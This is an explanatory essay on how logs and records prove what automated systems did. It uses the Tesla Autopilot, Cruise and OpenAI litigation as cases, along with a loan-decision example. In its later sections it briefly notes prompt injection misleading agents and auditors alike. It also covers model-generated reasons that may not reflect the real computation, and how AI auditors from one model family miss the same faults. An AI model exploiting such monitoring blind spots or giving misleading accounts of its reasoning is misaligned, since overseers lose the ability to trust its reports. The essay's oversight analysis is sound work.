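The expert was a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla had proposed switching the unit on to see what it held, but he objected strongly because it might then update its software and overwrite the snapshot. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the data within minutes.

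*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, includes Tesla's explanation. The company normally indexes each snapshot by the number of the car's Autopilot computer, and the separate files by a trip number. Staff searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Tesla later accepted that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

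The plaintiffs argued that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from the Autopilot team that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. This is hard to reconcile with the data having been on the servers throughout. The deletion may have removed the index entries and left the files, which would also explain the failed searches, but this is a guess.

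The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by deciding the case in their favour, or at least by treating the alleged defect in Autopilot as proved. Courts usually impose such severe penalties only if a company disobeyed an order wilfully or in bad faith. Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally. She ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data themselves.

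Both sides then used the recovered data at trial. In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At the reported speed of 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn the driver. After the plaintiffs had found the data, Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company would never have hidden evidence so helpful to its case, which is a fair point about motive.

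In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million in compensation. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to a Chinese technology site, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the total to about $172 million.

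### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors, misled the regulator even though it had handed over the evidence. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

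The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out what NHTSA, the road safety regulator, learned the next day:

- In a morning video call, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video of it, but because of technical problems the part with the dragging did not play.
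- In the afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that had to cover events before, during and after the crash. It left out the dragging.
- The same day, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video that did include the dragging.

Cruise did not correct the written report or mention the dragging in the follow-up it filed ten days after the crash. An official who relied on the call and the reports would have thought the car had stopped and stayed there, but the full video showed it moving off with the woman underneath. Even the full video did not show why the car moved, which depended on what its software had detected.

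Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had provided a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. They gave the company credit for cooperating, publishing the findings of its own investigation and removing the employees responsible.

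Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, and the injured woman received a settlement of at least $8 million. The company's chief executive and another co-founder resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise cut a quarter of its staff. The fines were small compared with these losses, but both the crash and the false report contributed to the losses.

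### OpenAI and two sets of conversations

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI declined to give the estate Soelberg's full chat history (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

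The public part of Soelberg's chat history comes from hours of videos he posted of himself scrolling through his chats. The videos include no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. The complaint says that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. The estate can't establish that from the videos, because Soelberg chose what to show in them. OpenAI would have to release more of the chats to rebut it in public.

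OpenAI's statement at the time did not address the allegation. OpenAI may have reasonably waited for a court order, since his mother's estate was asking for Soelberg's chats. Soelberg's own estate has sued OpenAI separately.

In the other case, OpenAI accuses the family of quoting chat logs selectively. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The family had found thousands of his chat logs after his death, according to the AI Incident Database's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), so they did not need to get them from the company. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats" that needed more context. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, which keeps them from the public, and said that it wanted to limit how much sensitive material it cited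 publicly. In December the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents allege that it coached him in planning his death. Both claims could be true of the same transcripts, because a count of warnings, like any extract, leaves out the rest of what ChatGPT wrote. A court that has the full transcripts can at least read what follows any passage that either side quotes.

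The rulings in these cases have mostly been procedural. On 3 February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined both lawsuits with ten others so one judge could manage them all. OpenAI supported this, while Adam's father and the bank that represents Adams's estate opposed it. The order barred disclosure motions until the new judge took over, so the estate could not ask a court to make OpenAI hand over the chats before then. The two sides still had to negotiate in good faith over outstanding requests.

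*OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (The Answer San Diego) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's own estate. By July the San Francisco group had grown to about two dozen lawsuits. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could take years. None of these rulings settled whether Adams's estate gets the full history.

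Courts have ruled on chat logs more directly in other cases, with different results:

- In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until 17 April, eight days after the lawsuit began, to hand a man's chat logs to lawyers for a woman who says that he stalked her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* covers the order.
- In June a New York judge blocked a demand for a user's ChatGPT records, because the user had been doing legal research for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).
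- On 3 December a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chats of the Tumbler Ridge school shooter sealed.

The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning in the last case. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, a police investigation and a US law that restricts disclosure of electronic communications. The judge replied that the police had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and OpenAI had not shown that the US law applied to ChatGPT. Most of the chats are due for release on 8 December, without the parts about making weapons.

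Privacy is a stronger objection to handing over chats when the users have nothing to do with the dispute. In a letter about the New York Times case, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI pointed out that courts do not let someone who sues Google look through millions of strangers' emails. But the privacy at stake is the users', and a company that invokes it may also want to hide embarrassing answers. A judge can address both concerns by reading the disputed chats in private before deciding who else may see them.

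### Letting the auditor choose the entries

A regulator can prevent favourable extracts by choosing the entries itself from a log that the lender has already committed to. The procedure has four steps:

1. Every evening the lender sends the regulator its top hash and the number of entries.
2. Some time later, the regulator draws entry numbers at random.
3. The lender hands over those entries, each with an inclusion proof.
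4. The regulator counts any entry the lender can't produce as faulty until the lender explains what happened to it.

Suppose 5% of the lender's refusals are based on a wrong figure. If the lender chooses 300 refusals for the regulator to check, it can easily choose 300 without errors. A random sample of 300 would contain 15 errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. If the regulator finds errors in six of the sampled entries and the lender can't produce another nine, the sample's error rate is between 2% and 5%, depending on how many of the missing entries are wrong.

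The lender has to commit before the draw, because otherwise it could alter the chosen entries first. It must also be unable to influence the draw. If the entry numbers were generated from the top hash, nobody would have to supply random numbers, but the lender could add a harmless dummy entry, which changes the top hash and therefore the draw, and keep trying until it liked the result. If each draw has a 5% chance of missing every faulty entry, the lender would need about 20 attempts on average. The regulator can prevent this by generating the entry numbers from the result of a public lottery held after the lender has committed.

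The period the logs cover matters as well as how they are selected. In March 2026 the judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs were from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Even a random sample of logs from after the filter was installed would be poor evidence of how often ChatGPT had reproduced such text before.

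Checking randomly drawn entries doesn't help much when a company says its log doesn't contain one particular record. The company can prove that the record is absent if it keeps the entries in order. Suppose a lender stores applications in a Merkle tree, sorted by number, and proves that 58212 is in position 7 and 58214 is in position 8. Application 58213 would have to be between them, and there is no position there. An auditor also has to check that the tree is sorted, because otherwise 58213 could be somewhere else in it.

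If Tesla had kept incoming snapshots in such a list, sorted by vehicle, it would have had to produce either the snapshot or proof of a gap. Tesla's staff would have failed to prove a gap and learned that their search was wrong, even if nobody at the company meant to hide anything.

### Copies and receipts outside the company

The plaintiffs in the Tesla case succeeded because a copy of the crash data existed outside the company's control. They were lucky that the Highway Patrol had kept the control units for five years and that nothing had overwritten the file. greentheonly told the Washington Post that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not recover it from a similar crash today.

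The upload confirmation stored in the car mattered almost as much as the snapshot, because without it Tesla could have maintained that the upload had failed and that the car held the only copy. Such a confirmation is also tiny, so it can survive in places where nobody would store the full record.

A more reliable arrangement would be for the car to send an encrypted copy of each snapshot to an independent company. The manufacturer would hold one key and a court-appointed custodian another, and opening the file would require both, so neither could browse drivers' journeys alone. But the manufacturer could block access by refusing to use its key or claiming to have lost it. If there were three keyholders and any two could open the file, the custodian and the third keyholder could do so without the manufacturer.

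The copy also has to be readable. The plaintiffs in the Benavides case complained that some of Tesla's data arrived in an "unsearchable and unusable format", while Tesla said it had complied with an order to supply the data in usable form. A company can avoid such disputes by depositing a description of every field and a program that opens the files. Someone outside the company should try to open a sample before any dispute arises.

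### Giving people their own record

The lender could send each applicant their log entry with the refusal letter. A short entry and its inclusion proof of about 672 bytes would fit in a printed QR code. The applicant could show it to a lawyer years later, and checking the proof would reveal any edits the applicant had made.

Refused applicants can also pool their entries to check whether the lender's list is complete. Suppose the lender gives a regulator a list of refusals that it says is complete but that leaves out 5% of them. If a charity collects the entries of 50 refused applicants, there is a 92% chance that at least one of those entries is missing from the list.

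People's own log entries leave out events that concern everyone, such as the change to the cut-off. Some people harmed by an AI system have no entries because they never used it. Adams, for example, never used ChatGPT, so a right to her own chats would have given her nothing. Giving relatives access raises another problem, because a teenager may have told a chatbot things he would never have wanted his parents to read.

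### Penalties for false statements

Penalties for false statements give a company a reason to be truthful when nobody else has the record. Cruise left information out of its report even though such laws applied, but the laws then led to an admission, three years of supervision and probably more careful reports.

The Tesla ruling shows a weakness in relying on penalties. The heaviest ones usually require proof of intent, and the best evidence of intent is often inside the company. Bloom's order to repay the plaintiffs' costs did not require such proof. Penalties of that kind are easier to impose but too small to deter a large company.

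Courts and regulators could make penalties more effective by asking for a signed statement of the search, listing the systems that staff searched, the terms they used, what they found and what they withheld. In the Tesla case, the statement would have listed two searches for identification numbers. The plaintiffs could then have asked for a third search, for all files that arrived on the night of the crash. A company that had made an honest mistake would have found it this way, while hiding the files on purpose would have required a much more detailed lie.

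The remedies would have changed the three cases in different ways:

| Remedy | Tesla | Cruise | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor chooses from a committed log | Would have exposed the wrong denial, if the log covered uploads | Little change, since NHTSA had the full video within a day | Could prove that Soelberg's chats were complete once a court ordered their release |
| Copy or receipt elsewhere | Did settle whether the record existed, by luck | Little change, for the same reason | Would let a court obtain the chats without relying on OpenAI's search |
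| People get their own record | Would have given the victims the snapshot years earlier | Would have let the injured woman correct the report | Did help Raine's parents; no help to Adams's estate |
| Penalties for false statements | Limited without proof of intent | Produced the admission, but only afterwards | Little change, since the complaint alleges a refusal, not a false statement |

A shared log would have helped least in the Cruise case, because the regulator, NHTSA, already had the decisive video. The agency needed someone to watch it to the end and compare it with the written report.

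### Logs that regulators hold

A regulator could avoid asking companies for logs by collecting them all in advance. The US securities industry has done this with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders, changes, cancellations and trades in US shares and listed options. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012, two years after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Investigators of the crash had to piece together data from many separate markets, and took almost five months to publish their full explanation.

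Brokers now submit each day's records by 8 a.m. the next day and must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. The stock exchanges and FINRA jointly own the system, a FINRA subsidiary runs it, and SEC staff can search it. No single broker therefore controls it, although the exchanges that own it also submit records to it.

Its greatest advantage is that two parties report the same event. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it, and software flags any report without a match. A broker that wanted to hide an order would need the exchange to leave it out as well. Investigators can also search the database without warning the firm they suspect, so the firm has no chance to prepare a favourable extract.

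The system has cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost about $37 million to $55 million a year to run. By 2025 the annual budget was close to $250 million, not counting what brokers paid for their own reporting systems.

Critics also object that the government should not be able to look through millions of innocent people's investments, and that a single database of them is a tempting target for hackers. Investors sued the SEC in 2024, arguing that the system is an unconstitutional search. The SEC dropped the requirement to report social security numbers in 2020, and the requirement to report individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth in February 2025. Regulators can still use a code to follow one investor's trades, and can ask the broker for the name when they need it.

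In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for dividing the costs between exchanges and brokers. The SEC has since relaxed some requirements to save money and begun reviewing the whole system.

A similar database for AI lending decisions would be small by comparison. If 1,000 lenders each sent 10,000 two-kilobyte entries a day, the regulator would receive 20 gigabytes a day. Agreeing on a common format and finding a second party to report each decision would be harder. Credit bureaus could report which applicants a lender had looked up, but only the lender sees the score and the cut-off.

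Crash records are probably the best candidate for sending directly to a regulator, because serious crashes are rare and the files matter a great deal. A car could send its snapshot to the regulator and the manufacturer at the same time. In the Benavides case, NHTSA would then have had a copy on the night of the crash.

Chat logs are the least suitable logs for a government archive, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Such an archive would be more intrusive than any record of share trades. A regulator could instead hold only the daily top hashes and leave the conversations with the company. It could use the hashes to check any chats that a court ordered the company to produce, but not to recover chats that the company had deleted.

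## Judging what a log proves

A regulator receives 180 days of the lender's logs, including the refusal of application 58213. Before drawing conclusions, it has to ask whether the software made the entries at the time, whether anyone could have changed them, whether any are missing, whether the lender handed over everything, and whether the record explains what happened. Each question needs its own evidence, and a bad answer to one can't be offset by the others.

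### When the software made the entry

A timestamp from the lender's own computer is weak evidence of when the software made an entry, but outside facts can narrow the time. Suppose the entry contains a reference number that the credit bureau issued at 10:42:05, and a witness signed a top hash covering the entry at 11:00. The regulator then knows that the software made the entry within those roughly 18 minutes, whatever the lender's clock showed. The loan officer opened the case at 11:05, so the officer's review needs a separate entry under a later top hash.

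The timing of a log entry matters most when the entry gives a reason for a decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out that a reason written after the decision may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from an excuse. US courts have a similar rule for government agencies. In 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency may expand on the reasons it gave at the time of its decision but may not add new ones. If a lender's log gives "debts too high for income" in March and the lender tells the regulator in June that the real problem was an unstable job, the later reason deserves little weight.

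### Who could have changed it

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest party that could not have falsified it without detection. The last column shows who still could:

| Grade | Record | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | The AI system, or anyone who handles the account |
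| 1 | Logs held by the provider or operator | The company that holds them, but not the AI system |
| 2 | Signed entries in a log with outside witnesses | The provider, by making false entries before a witness signs the top hash |
| 3 | Witnessed records made in attested execution | Someone who breaks into the protected hardware |

A log in the lender's ordinary database gets grade 1, however careful the lender is, or grade 0 if an agent can write to that database. Sending top hashes to witnesses raises the log to grade 2, but the lender's software could still have saved a false score of 0.41. Attested execution would expose this by showing which code produced the score, although it can't show that the code worked correctly.

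A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. Suppose a witnessed log contains the score, but the lender keeps the officer's review in its own spreadsheet. The regulator then has grade 2 evidence that the model gave a score of 0.47, but only grade 1 evidence that a person checked the refusal.

The grade a regulator needs depends on what it suspects. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how well different audits would catch four kinds of fault and found that moving from grade 2 to grade 3 made no difference. When they added a fifth kind, in which the provider invents records before committing to them, evidence of grade 2 or lower never revealed it. The lender had little reason to falsify one applicant's score before anyone complained, so grade 2 is probably enough for application 58213. Grade 2 evidence would be less convincing if the regulator suspected that the lender had been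 disguising a rule against one nationality from the start.

Entries with the same grade can also deserve different weight. If an entry shows that an engineer raised the cut-off without approval, the regulator can reasonably believe it even at grade 1, because the lender had a reason to delete it and didn't. An entry showing that a manager approved the change needs better support because it helps the lender.

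### A genuine record of only part of the event

A log can be free of tampering and still contain only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress this point ("integrity is not coverage") and cite measurements by Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company, on its own register of 3,413 public web addresses.

Certisyn's instrument read and hashed up to 8,388,608 bytes of each page. The company excluded 82 addresses because the instrument might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those had returned exactly that number of bytes. The hash of a cut-off page is correct, and a witness could sign it, but it is evidence only about the part that the instrument read. The lender would have the same problem if its software saved and hashed only the first 4,000 characters of a credit report.

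Certisyn's other measurement shows that a size check can't replace a hash. Of 298 pages whose hash changed between readings, 294 (nearly 99%) had the same length as before, so comparing only lengths would have missed those changes.

These figures come from one company's examination of its own system, so they don't show how often logs in general are incomplete. They do show that neither fault would go away with a higher grade of evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require a statement of scope for every record that matters to the conclusion. It has three parts, shown here with invented details for the lender:

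- **Whether the recording finished.** The export ran to the end, and no document reached the size limit.
- **What the record was drawn from.** It covers all consumer loan decisions by version 4.2 over the 180 days.
- **What was left out, and why.** It omits 312 test applications that involved no real person, and 1,140 that applicants withdrew before the model scored them.

Without such a statement, the record supports conclusions only about the events it contains. The lender writes the statement itself and could lie, but a specific claim gives the regulator something to check. The regulator can ask for the 312 test applications and see whether any belonged to real people.

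### Counting against someone else's records

A record that only the audited company writes cannot prove that nothing is missing. Brandes takes this result from Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The regulator needs a second record, preferably from someone with a different interest in the outcome.

Suppose the software company charges the lender for each decision. The lender's accounts show that it paid for 1,800,000 decisions in the period, while the log contains 1,799,950. The count exposes a gap of 50 at once. If the regulator instead picked 1,000 of the paid decisions at random and looked for them in the log, its chance of hitting one of the 50 would be

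1 − (1 − 50/1,800,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7%

It would have to look up more than 100,000 decisions for a 95% chance.

Equal totals would not prove that the log was complete. If 50 decisions were missing and the log contained another 50 twice, the totals would match. The regulator should compare application numbers where both records have them, and otherwise compare totals for each day and each outcome.

The pattern of missing decisions is often more informative than the number. If all 50 come from the same hour, a crash is the likely explanation, but if they are spread over six months, the regulator should look at what they have in common. The lender refuses 40% of applicants, so about 20 of 50 randomly lost decisions would be refusals. The chance of 35 or more refusals would be about one in 60,000, so a count that high would suggest that the decisions were not lost at random.

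Accidental faults can cause much bigger gaps than this. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how many entries were lost when several programs wrote to the same log at once. With two programs, 9.66% of the entries disappeared without any warning, and with eight, 31.32% did. Nobody had tampered with the log, and a hash of the finished file would have matched. Jing also found that software reading the log silently skipped damaged lines, so the regulator should count the lines in the file as well as the entries the lender's search tool finds.

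The second count has to be independent of the log. If the accounting software takes its total from the log, the two figures will match however many decisions are missing. The regulator can avoid this by asking who first produced each number. The lender's bank knows how many loans it paid out, the credit bureau knows how many applicants the lender looked up, and a postal company may know how many refusal letters it delivered. None of these counts covers every decision, but to hide refusals, a lender would need more than one of these firms to change their records.

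When nobody has a full count of decisions, an independent list of some of them can give an estimate of the share the log contains. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack made this kind of estimate by tracing random messages back to transcripts. If a charity has collected 200 refusal letters and the log contains 190 of those refusals, the log probably covers about 95% of all refusals, with a margin of error from roughly 91% to 97%. The estimate is too high if people whose entries are missing were less likely to contact the charity.

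### What an extract can support

If the lender hands over only an extract of its log, the regulator can still draw some conclusions. According to Brandes, Zhao sorts claims about AI agents into those the records support, those they contradict and those they leave undecided. The tester must specify the rule, its scope and the relevant records in advance.

If the lender claims that a person reviews every refusal, one unreviewed refusal contradicts the claim, even if the lender chose the extract. But 300 reviewed refusals in the same extract can't establish the claim, because the lender may have left out unreviewed ones. If the regulator drew the 300 at random from a committed log, they would support the weaker claim that a person reviews at least 99% of refusals.

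If a regulator is refused the rest of the log, it should record the claim as undecided. The refusal doesn't prove that the rest contains something bad, but without that record, someone may later summarize the 300 good cases as a clean result.

### What a complete, genuine log leaves out

Brandes separates four questions about the record of a decision: whether it has the required fields, whether its contents are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Software can check only the fields, so a record can pass every such check and still be false. Even a complete and true record can describe a bad decision.

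The log may not show why the model decided as it did. If the lender's model is a simple formula, the regulator can recalculate how much the debts lowered the score. If it is a large language model, the reason it gives, such as "debts too high for income", is just more generated text and may not describe the calculation behind the refusal. Longer reasoning text has the same weakness, and it can also be sincere but wrong, like the Hugging Face attackers' descriptions of a strict scorer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Reasoning text is still worth logging because it suggests explanations that an investigator can test.

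Testing a claim about why a model made a recommendation means asking what it would have done with a different input, and the log contains only the real one. For example, a regulator may want to know whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have got it with debts of €6,000. The regulator could look for a similar applicant with lower debts, but that person would probably differ in other ways too. Rerunning the same version of the model with only the debts changed would give a better answer, though it wouldn't show whether the loan officer would have overruled a different recommendation.

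The log also can't show whether the refusal was fair or lawful. A score of 0.47 against a cut-off of 0.50 shows that the lender applied its rule correctly, but the rule may discriminate. To find out, the regulator needs a legal standard for how much difference between groups is acceptable, and it needs to know which groups the applicants belong to, which the log may omit to protect their privacy. And the log can't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

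Some harms never enter the log. The record of application 58213 ends when the letter goes out at 11:06. The applicant may then have lost a flat, or borrowed the €12,000 elsewhere at an interest rate they could not afford. Other people may have abandoned the online form because it did not accept their foreign address, so the model never scored them. Comparing the number of log entries with the software company's invoices won't reveal these people. The regulator has to learn about these harms from complaints, surveys or charities.

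### AI auditors that make the same mistakes

Few regulators can read 1.8 million log entries, so they will probably use an AI model for part of the work. If that model comes from the same family as the one being audited, both may miss the same problems. For example, if instructions hidden in a document mislead an agent, they will tend to mislead an auditor built on the same model. Models also tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own.

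Adding more AI auditors helps much less than their number suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent auditors that a group is worth:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of auditors and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the auditors always make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5, three auditors count as 1.5 independent ones, and no number of auditors counts as more than two.

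*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models worth about 2.18 independent judges.

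All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed on an answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time. A regulator that receives a unanimous report from several AI auditors should therefore give it less weight than it would give the same number of independent opinions. Judging sentences is different from auditing loans, and newer models may have different weaknesses, but the experiment shows that buying from several companies doesn't guarantee independent opinions.

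Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what a typical internal audit of an agent might achieve. A team inside the company uses a second agent from the same model family to check the first one's work, relying on grade 1 logs. Their model assumes three values:

- Each agent misses 10% of faults.
- 90% of the auditing agent's misses have a cause that it shares with the first agent.
- The team reports 60% of the faults that its agent finds.

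Out of 10,000 faults, the first agent misses 1,000. The auditing agent also misses 900 of those because of the shared cause. It catches about 99 of the other 100, and the team reports 59 of them, so the audit reveals 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed. If the two agents' errors were unrelated, the auditing agent would catch 900 and the team would report 540, or 54%.

The 5.9% follows from assumed values, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the shared proportion varies between 80% and 95% and the reporting rate between 40% and 80%. The calculation leaves out faults that the human team would find without its agent, and it applies only to faults that leave a trace in a grade 1 log. The audit misses every case in which an operator rewrites the log afterwards, because its evidence can't reveal the change.

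Hiring an outside firm would not help much if the firm used the same model. In the calculation, an external auditor with the same model family and a witnessed log finds 8.9% of the hardest kind of missed faults. An internal team with different models, fixed rule-based checks and attested records finds 51.6%, or 30.6% under more cautious assumptions. Companies often present an outside auditor as proof of independence, so a regulator should also ask which model the auditor used.

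The regulator can do much of the work without AI. An ordinary program can count entries, check hashes and confirm that every score below 0.50 led to a refusal. This avoids relying on the same model as the lender, but the program can still rely on the same data. If both read credit reports through software that drops page three, neither will find the debt listed there. The regulator should get at least a few of the reports directly from the credit bureau.

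### Does logging produce accountability or paperwork?

Some scholars doubt that better records make organisations answer for what they do. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and can become rituals that reassure people. A lender could pass such an audit by showing its logging policy, even if its model refuses loans to the wrong people.

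Logging may also change what people write. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's claim that transparency makes people hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. A loan officer who agreed with the model because 40 cases were left to clear might give the reason as "debts too high". Nguyen's concern is openness to the public on matters that require expertise, so the argument is weaker for a confidential log read by someone who understands lending. Even then, the officer would have a reason to lie.

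Brandes cites some evidence for these worries from a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed changes in their organisation called them positive, but some described colleagues who classified events favourably, adjusted the timing of records or falsified them.

Brandes also examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. EU law requires platforms to explain why the content broke the rule they cite, but 18 of the statements had no written text that did so. A language model classified the statements and Brandes checked its work. The sample is small, and the users may have received fuller explanations. Even so, a platform can fill in every required box without answering the most important question, which is why the content broke the rule. A standard automatic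 check has the same limitation. When applied to a record format that Brandes designed, it accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route for a challenge were all blank.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) give the best-known defence of record-keeping in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They want records to suit the people who will review them, and to cover how an organisation commissioned and built a system as well as what the system decided. Reviewers could then assess both single decisions and the whole process. This partly answers the complaint that seeing a system is different from understanding it. An outsider who reads only the scores can't learn much about why an application was refused, but one who also knows who raised the cut-off, when and why can ask that person to justify the change.

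*Transparent to whom* concludes that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience, and keeping records does not create one. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whom Brandes quotes, defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to others who can question them, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. A log helps with the explanation and makes the questions more precise, but those others still have to judge the conduct and impose any consequences.

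The Tesla crash in Key Largo supports both sides. The car's snapshot helped the victims only once their expert had found it and a jury with the power to award damages could see it. But without the snapshot, the jury would have had much less evidence of what the car had detected. The critics are right that a log nobody challenges is mostly paperwork, but that is a reason to give someone the power to challenge it. If the log were abolished, that person would have only the company's word.

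A regulator can check which kind of log the lender has by asking what the lender changed because of it in the past year, such as refusals it reversed, faulty versions it withdrew or unapproved settings it changed back. If the lender changed nothing in a year with more than three million decisions, either the model is almost faultless or nobody acts on the log. The regulator can find out which by checking a few hundred refusals itself.
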